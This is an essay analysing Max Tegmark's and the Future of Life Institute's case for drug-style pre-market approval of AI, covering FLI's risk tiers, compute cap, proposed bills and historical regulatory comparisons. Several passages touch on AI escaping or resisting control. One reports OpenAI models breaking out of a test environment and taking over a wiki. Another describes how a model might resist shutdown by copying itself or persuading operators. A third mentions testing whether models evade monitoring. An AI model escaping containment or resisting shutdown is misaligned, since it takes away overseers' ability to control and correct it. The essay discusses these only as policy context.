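# Max Tegmark's argument that AI should meet safety law like drugs, food and aircraft

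## The argument and where Tegmark has made it

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that governments should treat AI companies as they treat drug makers and aircraft builders. A company would have to show independent experts that a powerful system is acceptably safe before selling it. On 2 February 2026, he told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics by video link that the United States and Canada have "less regulation on AI than on sandwiches" (*Evidence*, 2026). He gave the example of opening a café in Montreal where a health inspector finds 52 rats in the kitchen. The inspector could stop him selling sandwiches, but would have to let him sell an "AI girlfriend for 12-year-olds" or release a superintelligence (AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all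 cognitive tasks) instead, because both are legal.

Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. It lobbies governments, gives research grants and runs public campaigns. Many people first heard of it in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause.

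### The premises

Without the rats, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies in other industries whose products can do grave harm must show that those products are acceptably safe before they sell them.
2. AI can do harm as grave, or graver.
3. AI companies face no such requirement.

Therefore AI companies should face one.

This is an argument from consistency, which makes it unusually portable. It needs no theory of how a machine might escape human control. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly can still accept that AI does grave harm, on the strength of teenage suicides alone. An opponent has to deny one of the premises or find a difference between AI and medicines that matters. (The law on food, drugs and aircraft is messier than the first premise suggests, and a café inspection is not really a review before sale.)

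Tegmark's argument uses three legal ideas. Pre-market approval means that nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence for it and approved it. A pharmacy, for example, cannot stock a new blood-pressure pill until the regulator has reviewed the trials. Burden of proof determines who must produce that evidence. In a driving test, the learner has to show that she can drive, rather than the examiner having to show that she would crash. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a shopkeeper leaves a floor wet and owes a customer for a broken wrist. Tegmark wants all three, but liability alone would do little against the largest harms he has in mind, since no company could pay for them.

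Tegmark also predicts that AI companies would compete to make safe products if they had the same incentive as other regulated industries. Drug makers, airlines and restaurants put their ingenuity into safe products, he told the Commons committee, "because those are the ones that they're allowed to sell". He said he blamed the lack of rules, not the companies, for what the companies do now. If Canada legislated, he expected American firms to "squeal" and threaten to leave but then stay, as OpenAI did in the European Union after threatening to quit over the EU's AI Act.

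One precedent is weak evidence for a forecast about a whole industry. The forecast also assumes that a company can find out which of its products are safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who testified alongside Tegmark, told the committee that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Tegmark partly agreed, saying that nobody knows how to guarantee that a current AI product won't help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government. Taken literally, his rule would therefore at first keep the most capable general-purpose systems off the Canadian market. He seemed content with that, because he expected companies to replace them with tools that people can control.

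### From biosafety labs to a federal licence

Before he compared AI with food, Tegmark compared it with research on dangerous viruses, which scientists may do only in secure laboratories and under close government oversight. He made the comparison in a September 2023 interview, Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, and said that AI in the United States had no such rules. The interviewer objected that a laboratory had leaked anyway and many people had died. Tegmark answered that this called for stronger rules. That reply is a little too easy, since the failure of one set of rules is no evidence that a stricter set would work. But the laboratory comparison has an advantage over the later ones because it covers research as well as sale. A sufficiently capable AI system could do damage from inside its developer's computers, before anyone has bought it.

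On 24 October 2023 Tegmark made a fuller case to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised to educate senators about AI. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), he used the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as models for regulating AI. He argued that by creating these agencies, Congress gave the country safe air travel and the world's leading pharmaceutical industry.

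His warning came from nuclear power. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had developed the defective mechanism, had spotted the design problem, and the company's customers never heard about it. For more than thirty years after the accident, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants. Tegmark's moral was that weak regulation can cost an industry more than strict regulation does, and he used it to answer the complaint that safety rules stifle innovation. He made five recommendations:

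1. Independent audits and a licence before deployment, both for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrow systems in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. The developer carries the burden of proof. Auditors start before training, and monitoring continues after release, much as drug companies must go on reporting side effects.
2. Compulsory cybersecurity standards for advanced developers, with registration of large computer purchases, leases and training runs.
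3. A central federal authority for general-purpose AI. Existing agencies would keep most narrow AI, such as systems for banking or health care.
4. Liability for developers of advanced general-purpose systems. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover text that an AI system generates.
5. More federal money for research on AI safety, on measuring risks and on countermeasures.

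The first recommendation sets two standards. For most systems, auditors would ask whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks, which is roughly the question a drug regulator asks. For what Tegmark called uncontrollable AI, the state should refuse permission even to develop it until "we can be absolutely certain" that the safeguards suffice. No drug regulator demands absolute certainty. He also defined this class of AI as so far beyond human ability that people "by definition" cannot control it, so no evidence could ever justify a licence. The 2023 statement therefore combined FDA-style regulation of ordinary AI with something close to a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *UK AI Safety Summit*, its recommendations for Britain's AI summit that November, also called for a check before development, requiring companies to prove their experiments safe before developing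 advanced systems.

### Where the sandwich came from

Tegmark's Senate statement does not include the sandwich comparison, and he did not invent it. Six weeks earlier, on 12 September 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the CogX festival in London: "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." This is the earliest use that can be dated. Russell wanted a different remedy from Tegmark's. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he proposed red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. A system that crossed one would be taken off the market, and its developer would pay a tenth of its annual revenue. These penalties would mostly apply after a violation, so the comparison can be used to argue for more than one remedy.

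The earliest firm date for Tegmark's own use of the sandwich-shop comparison is the Ottawa hearing of February 2026, though he may well have used it in interviews before then. Others have picked it up from him. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet starts from it in *Why is AI so unregulated*, and observes that the usual reasons for leaving AI alone (technology is mostly good, governments regulate badly) apply to nearly everything that governments do regulate. The blogger guesses that rules about numbers moving around inside computers feel unnatural to people. If so, the comparison is a good choice because it makes software sound like an ordinary product.

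The other slogan, an "FDA for AI", was in use by July 2024, when the magazine *Noema* published an essay with nearly that title. The Future of Life Institute recommended the essay to its readers. In a CNBC interview that MIT News quotes, Tegmark made the same point without a slogan, calling AI the only American industry with no safety standards.

### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned from licensing to prohibition. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Accounts date the launch to either 21 or 22 October, probably because of time zones. Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) at 4:01 a.m. universal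 time on the 22nd, when it was still the evening of the 21st in California, where FLI issued its press release.

Both conditions go beyond what drug law requires. A drug maker has to persuade a regulator, but it does not need agreement from scientists at large or approval from the public. The statement is milder than the 2023 testimony in one respect, because it allows that people might one day build superintelligence safely.

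The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (the launch release, which FLI's website now dates to March 2026), names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed, as did two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

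The signatories had different reasons for signing. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, and wanted the public to have a say. Russell denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. Both positions would allow development to go ahead given good enough evidence of safety. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, and the actor Stephen Fry thought such a power would by definition be beyond human understanding or control. It is hard to see what evidence would satisfy either of them. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to products already on sale, complaining about companies that groom children and fill the internet with slop to sell advertisements. The signatories agree that nobody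 should build superintelligence now, but they would probably split if a company produced a convincing safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks fall below an accepted level.

Tegmark said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The published results of the survey FLI commissioned, which polled 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, do not support that wording. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% of respondents favoured fast, unregulated development, and the 95% appears to be everyone else. The full survey report (Future of Life Institute, 2025) puts support for slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI at nearly three quarters (73% in the press release). That leaves roughly 22% who backed neither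 option, and Tegmark's figure counts them as opponents of a race.

The question about superhuman AI itself is a closer match for his claim. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. (The article discloses that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The combined 64% is a strong result for a campaign to report, but it is 31 points below the 95% in his claim.

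### Children first

Three months later, in 2026, Tegmark led with children when he spoke to the Commons committee in Ottawa. The 2023 statement had focused on catastrophe, national security and extinction, and mentioned mental health only in a passage on social media. He told the committee about a Canadian whose network had traced more than 300 victims of chatbots, including cases of suicide and psychosis. Such a collection shows that people report serious harm, but not how common the harm is or how much of it the chatbots caused. He proposed that before releasing a chatbot or AI companion for children, a company should run "quick clinical trials" to check that the benefits outweigh the harms, as a drug company must check that a new pill for children does not increase suicidal thoughts.

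Leslie Church, a Liberal member, asked how one regulatory model could cover so many uses of AI. Tegmark said he would start with child safety because it was "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now". Once lawmakers had accepted that AI companies must meet safety standards, they could add a ban on helping with bioweapons, then a ban on releasing anything that could overthrow the government. He claimed, without giving a source, that about 95% of Republicans and Democrats agreed on protecting children, repeating a figure he had used for a different proposition. He called the alliance behind it the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

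This is sensible politics, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because a trial that counts suicidal thoughts among teenage users has no obvious counterpart for a system that might seize power. The softer framing also fit awkwardly with the rest of the panel. Tegmark insisted that he was "not talking about a pause on AI at all", only on products that do more harm than good, and pointed out that nobody says Canada has paused medicines because Health Canada turns away untested ones. Minutes earlier, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, had asked the same committee to prohibit superintelligence, and Krueger wanted the world to stop making advanced AI chips. Tegmark has also defended a ban, arguing against the policy analyst Dean Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

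FLI's campaigning moved in the same direction. A week after the hearing, it launched a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign called Protect What's Human. In March 2026 it agreed to help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps. That month it also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers included the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

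By September, events had renewed attention to loss of control. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had then taken over a German wiki for two months. Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Tegmark, Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach, and no one from the large AI companies. Three days later, Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that Tegmark thought Washington was finally taking the risks seriously and wanted an "FDA for AI".

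## What companies would have to show before release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, a short policy proposal dated 6 February 2025, gives the fullest account of the evidence Tegmark's side would demand. It sorts AI systems into five risk tiers by their potential for harm, and systems in the same tier face the same requirements. A regulator would ask three questions to place a system in a tier.

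1. Is it strong in autonomy? It is if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. FLI counts self-driving cars and trading bots as strong, and GPT-4 as weak.
2. Is it strong in generality? It is if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but an image generator does not.
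3. Is it strong in intelligence? It is if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks, and GPT-4 fails.

The number of yes answers gives the tier, from 0 to 3. Tier 4 depends only on computing power, which FLI measures in operations (single additions or multiplications).

| Tier | What puts a system there | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
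|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | National authorities audit the system's safety |
| 2 | Strong in two | The company registers with its national authority | National authorities approve the company's assessment, which must put the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | National authorities certify the company's formal proof that the system is secure, controllable, robust to malicious use and fitted with an off-switch that nobody can remove |
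| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibition until countries agree to lift the cap | The same prohibition |

In Tier 1, state auditors try to make the system misbehave, both from outside and with access to its inner workings. The company itself has to make the case that its system is safe only from Tier 2 onward, and FLI leaves it to the authorities to decide how much risk is too much.

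The relevant authorities are those of every country where people can use the system, which means every country if anyone can download the model. Future of Life Institute (2024) had already asked the US Senate to require thorough testing of advanced downloadable models, in secure environments suited to their risk.

FLI puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in Tier 1 because it is strong only in intelligence, beating every human at one narrow task. It also puts GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in Tier 1 because it would attempt almost any task but did many of them badly. It puts OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2 because it was just as general as GPT-3 and could answer science questions at PhD level.

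Counting strengths is a crude way to measure danger. FLI lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2 beside o3, so DeepMind would have to quantify the risk of major harm from a game-playing program. The tiers also group together systems that Tegmark would regulate differently. Debating Dean Ball on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that translation software deserved light rules and that a leading system for designing proteins or DNA obviously deserved stricter ones. Yet both would fall in Tier 1 if each works at expert level, because both are narrow tools that wait for instructions.

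Timing is also a problem. A company has to register a Tier 2 system, or get its plan for a Tier 3 system approved, before training starts. But the three questions are about what the finished system can do, which often surprises its developers. Only the compute cap uses a quantity that a company can calculate in advance.

### Where a 2026 agent would fall

By December 2026, an AI agent could finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a typical case. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked the company's Opus 5.5 model to restate a software toolkit's code in mathematical form. Given a couple of short prompts, the model produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs.

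Such an agent is strong in autonomy, which FLI defines as doing many-step work without much supervision. It is as general as GPT-4, which FLI already counted as strong in generality, and more capable than o3, which passed the intelligence test in early 2025. The agent therefore meets all three criteria and belongs in Tier 3.

FLI calls Tier 3 "AGI", which it expands as "autonomous general intelligence". AGI is considerably further off by another measure Tegmark has endorsed. In the debate with Ball, he cited a paper he had written with Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others, which scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the weaknesses. The three questions set a lower bar because a system can pass all of them and still have large gaps in its abilities.

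A company might try to get the same model into Tier 2 by selling it only as a chatbot that answers one question at a time. That would achieve little if customers could turn it into an agent again with a short program that feeds its answers back to it.

### Could anyone supply the proof?

For a formal proof, engineers first write a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what a program must always or never do. Someone then writes a proof that no possible input can make the program violate the specification, and a separate program checks every step. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that testers try, a proof covers every possible input.

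Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. FLI predicted in 2025 that AI would soon transform the writing of code and proofs, and it was right. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the project's output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

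These proofs are about the libraries, not about Claude. The libraries are ordinary software, made of explicit instructions, and a typical security property, such as never reading memory outside the program's allotted space, has an exact meaning. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted by training, which nobody can read as instructions. Researchers have proved modest facts about small networks, for instance that an image classifier gives the same answer when a few pixels change slightly. FLI asks for far more, including a proof that the system "will never resist being turned off".

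The hardest part may be writing that sentence as mathematics. A model could resist by copying itself to another computer, by talking the operator out of pressing the switch, or by some method nobody has thought of. A specification would have to cover all of these and describe the operators and computers mathematically. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, point out that a proof covers only its own specification and model of the program. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove. Keles, who is enthusiastic about formal verification, concedes that verified systems can still have bugs.

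A company could prove something more modest about the ordinary software around a model, for example that the program running it halts whenever an authorised person sends a stop signal. This proof would be useful and would partly meet the off-switch item in FLI's list, but it would not show that the model never gets around the switch.

FLI's proposed solution is for companies to sell ordinary code instead of the neural network. An AI system would turn what the network has learned into code, with a proof attached, and the company would release that code. The October results make the proof step more believable than it was in 2025. Extracting the code from a network is still only a hope, because the 123 libraries in those results were already code. In December 2026, no company could supply what Tier 3 requires for a general-purpose agent.

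### The compute cap

Deciding whether a system is in Tier 4 requires no such judgement, because a company can count the computing operations. A data centre running at the second limit, 10²⁰ operations a second, would reach the first limit in about 116 days.

New figures from Anthropic can be used to test the cap. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed the figures on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic has clarified that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

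Most of the year's Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of the training compute FLI would allow. A regulator applying the three questions would have put the agents among them in Tier 3, but the cap on training would have stopped none of them. The figure covers only most of the year's models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argued that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guessed that the model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If he is right, it would be the first Claude to hit the cap.

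A fixed cap on computation also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that the new techniques of 2026 have about the same effect as tripling the computation. A laboratory that used them and stopped just short of 10²⁷ could train a model that previously required about 3 × 10²⁷. Holding capability steady would require cutting the cap to a third, but FLI's table provides only for lifting it.

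Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was criticising a different limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan objected that this measure does not account for the second stage. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability.

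This objection applies only partly to FLI's cap, because the cap covers training as a whole. But the cap has the same underlying weakness, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan would rather combine a score for the finished model's abilities with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. FLI's first four tiers are also based on ability, so the cap makes most sense as a backstop in case someone misjudges what a system can do.

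This backstop is harder to enforce than it looked in February. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that governments could feasibly verify how people use AI chips, because essentially one company makes the most advanced ones. Verification works best if dangerous models need enormous numbers of chips. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train one, many more data centres could do it, and inspectors would have to watch them all.

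It is unclear whether FLI's limit on use applies to each conversation or to all of a company's customers together. Nesov guesses that one recent Claude model uses about 450 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. At the usual two operations per parameter, that is 9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A single conversation at 100 tokens a second would then run about a million times below the limit. A company's customers together would reach it at about 110 million tokens a second, so a harmless product could become illegal because many people used it.

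### Naming harms instead of defining superintelligence

Ball objected to a ban on superintelligence mainly because Congress would have to define the term. He imagined a future GPT-7 that solves old problems in mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and writes code and reasons about law better than any person. He said such a system might be quite safe, but almost any legal definition of superintelligence would cover it.

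Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It would list the outcomes that society refuses to accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. The company would then have to make a safety case, and if it could not convince independent experts, it would be told to "come back when you can". Ball's GPT-7 could go on sale, however clever it was, as long as its maker could show that it would do none of these things.

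This is a good answer to Ball's version of the objection. It also sensibly gives the work to the company, which knows more about its system than a legislator does. But two problems of definition recur elsewhere.

One difficulty is deciding which systems need a safety case, since nobody wants to require one for a spelling checker. In the debate, Tegmark suggested roughly any system that plausible experts think might cause harm, which is too loose for a statute. FLI's written answer is to use three questions about whether a system is autonomous, general and as good as human experts. A system that meets all three criteria is close to what most people mean by AGI, so the safety-case requirement would depend on a definition of AGI, as a ban would.

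Lawmakers would also have to decide which harms go on the list. Tegmark gave the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. He said it would have been foolish to respond by banning drugs that cause missing limbs, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead ask for evidence about every side effect. This is right about medicines, but it counts against a short list of forbidden outcomes for AI, since a law that named only bioweapons and coups would miss other serious harms. Covering every serious harm would risk what Ball predicted, that threatened industries would get job losses added to the list and use the regulator to keep competitors out.

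Senator Bernie Sanders's office gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence in its summary of his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Ball warned about this kind of wording, and it might already catch some products on sale. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This uses Tegmark's method of naming a harm instead of a level of intelligence.

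### When approval amounts to a ban

Tegmark accepts that a rule nobody can yet satisfy works as a ban. He told Ball that an FDA for AI would slow down the race to superintelligence because "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet", and that waiting 20 years to do it properly would be fine.

Such a rule still differs from an outright ban. A company with good enough evidence could get the restriction lifted for its own product, whereas lifting the prohibition in the Superintelligence Statement also depends on scientists at large and the public. A rule about sales also lets a company build a system and run it on its own premises, which a ban on development does not. Tegmark has supported restrictions on development too, saying later in the same debate that no one should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it.

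This bears on his assurance to the Canadian committee that he was not asking for a pause on AI. His comparison with Health Canada holds as long as some products pass. When Health Canada rejects one blood-pressure pill, patients can take another. But if no general-purpose agent could meet the standard, all of them would come off the market at once, including those already on sale, because FLI's 2025 table has no exception for existing systems. The people who use them would reasonably call that a pause.

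Tegmark can fairly say that his rules would let companies go on developing AlphaFold, cancer detectors and self-driving cars. FLI calls these tool AI, meaning AI that people can control with a degree of assurance that matches its risk tier.

His proposals to the Commons committee also went beyond products. He said governments should ban "digital gain-of-function research", his name for AI that builds better AI, and called this "a no-brainer". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. Depending on how the law defined such research, a ban could halt much of the leading laboratories' current work. Kaplan takes a milder position and wants to avoid self-improvement that humans do not oversee.

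### The 2026 bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill for US states from July 2026, relies less on the three questions. It would require independent safety testing of chatbots before deployment if children are likely to use them. Because the requirement depends on the audience, a companion app that FLI would have placed in a low tier in 2025 might need testing under the bill if teenagers are likely to use it. State attorneys general could enforce the law, and private citizens could sue to enforce it.

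A broader federal proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* by Hamza Chaudhry, followed on 4 December 2026. FLI argues for it on the grounds that AI systems evade human controls, can enable cyberattacks, and could help people build chemical and biological weapons. The bill would require independent safety testing before such systems are "used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones. In presenting the bill, FLI doesn't say who would do the testing or how dangerous a system would have to be to require a test or be banned.

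The word "used" may be the most important change from 2025. FLI's tiers set duties for training and for deployment, but leave it unclear whether a model counts as deployed when only the company's own staff can use it. A requirement to test before use would naturally cover a company that uses a new model in its own research months before selling it.

In the upper tiers of the 2025 scheme, the company also had to produce a risk estimate or a proof, which the state judged. Under the new bill, independent testers would examine the system instead, which is easier to arrange but requires less of the company. In 2025 FLI proposed to ban systems above a fixed amount of computing power, but it now proposes to ban systems that are too dangerous. The new criterion fits Kaplan's figures better than a cap at 10²⁷ does, but somebody will have to decide what counts as too dangerous.

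## Whether the comparisons with food, drugs, aircraft and reactors are accurate

The Future of Life Institute states the first premise very broadly, saying that companies in any other sector, "from automobiles and pharmaceuticals to sandwiches", must give satisfactory evidence of safety before they release a product. Only the pharmaceuticals example fits American law. American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards and can force a recall. (European carmakers need approval first.) Sandwich makers submit no evidence about their sandwiches.

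### Food

A café owner in most American cities needs a permit from the local health department, which usually inspects the kitchen before opening day and returns unannounced. Inspectors check fridge temperatures, hand-washing and vermin, and can close the café immediately if they find a serious hazard. Nobody reviews the menu, so the owner can invent a sandwich and sell it the same day. The same is true in Montreal, where the permit comes from Quebec's agriculture ministry. Tegmark's story of the 52 rats is accurate about the inspector's power to stop sales, but the inspector has to find the rats because the café doesn't have to prove that it has none.

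Food law does require additives to be shown safe before they are sold. Since 1958, American companies have had to show the FDA a reasonable certainty that a new preservative or sweetener is harmless before putting it in food. The rule exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe, such as vinegar. The FDA has long let companies decide for themselves that their ingredients qualify, without telling the agency. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore ending this practice.

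### Drugs

Medicines are Tegmark's best comparison. A company that wants to sell a new drug carries the burden of proof throughout. It first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the first human trial. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tries it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. FDA reviewers then decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms for the patients who would take it.

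FLI gets some of the details wrong. It claims that the FDA approves only drugs whose side effects are "quantified below an acceptable level", but no such general level exists. The FDA approves cancer drugs with side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill, because untreated cancer is worse. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at FLI, writes in the 2024 *Noema* essay *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that a new drug must match or beat the medicines already on sale. But the law requires only substantial evidence that the drug works, and a trial against a placebo is often enough. An AI rule that copied drug law would therefore allow some dangerous systems if they were useful enough.

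### Thalidomide and sulfanilamide

Tegmark was wrong on almost every point when he said that the unregulated sale of thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 100,000 babies in America and led to the creation of the FDA.

The agency is much older than the scandal. Congress passed the first federal food and drug law in 1906 and assigned government chemists to enforce it. Their bureau took the name FDA in 1930. The 1906 law mainly required honest labels. Javorsky recounts that in 1916 the chemists tested Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment and found mostly mineral oil, and that Stanley paid a $20 fine.

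Review before sale came out of a different disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous industrial solvent and sold it without testing its safety, which no law required. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. A year later Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

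That law was 22 years old when an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. It was weaker than today's, because an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month at the agency, knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The company visited dozens of times to press her, and some of her colleagues criticised her. Reports of birth defects arrived from Europe in 1961, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

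Javorsky puts the number of children with severe defects at 10,000 or more worldwide, so Tegmark's figure for America alone is about ten times the usual worldwide estimate. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, though later researchers think it missed some. Many of the American cases resulted from a gap in the 1938 law, which let the company give pills to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. The 1962 amendments closed the gap by regulating trials and requiring patients' informed consent. They also made companies prove that a drug works, and ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA didn't object in time.

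The actual history supports Tegmark's case better than his own version does. The United States had a regulator that demanded evidence, and it largely escaped the thalidomide disaster that struck West Germany, where the maker could sell the drug without such a review. Canada is a partial exception, because it also reviewed new drugs before sale, but its regulator allowed thalidomide and more than 100 Canadian children were born with defects. Requiring companies to submit evidence protected people only where someone like Kelsey read it sceptically.

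### Aircraft

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each design. The maker has to prove that the design meets the agency's rules, and it does most of the calculations and test flights. The FAA also certifies the factory and each finished aircraft. Because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything, the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the maker's own employees.

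The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this arrangement can fail. The FAA approved it in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. Boeing had added software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

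So the kind of rule Tegmark wants was in force, and Boeing had satisfied it on paper. A regulator that judges a company's evidence is limited by what the company tells it, and delegation makes that problem worse. Having a regulator still mattered after the second crash, when authorities around the world grounded every MAX within days and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed the software.

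### Reactors

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It has to show how the plant would withstand a list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and the NRC's staff and an independent committee of experts review its analysis.

FLI's 2025 proposal says the company must also put the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Tegmark has used a figure of one in 10,000, which is closer to the NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core, also one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The one in a million comes from the NRC's 1986 policy statement on safety goals, which proposed it for a large release of radioactive material into the environment. Such a release is rarer than core damage because the containment building usually holds. With roughly 95 American reactors, one in 10,000 implies a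 damaged core about once a century, and one in a million implies a large release about once in 10,000 years.

Neither number is a legal limit. They are goals that guide the NRC's decisions, and its licensing rules have rested mainly on engineering requirements. (An executive order in May 2025 told the NRC to overhaul those rules by November 2026, so some of the procedure may have changed.)

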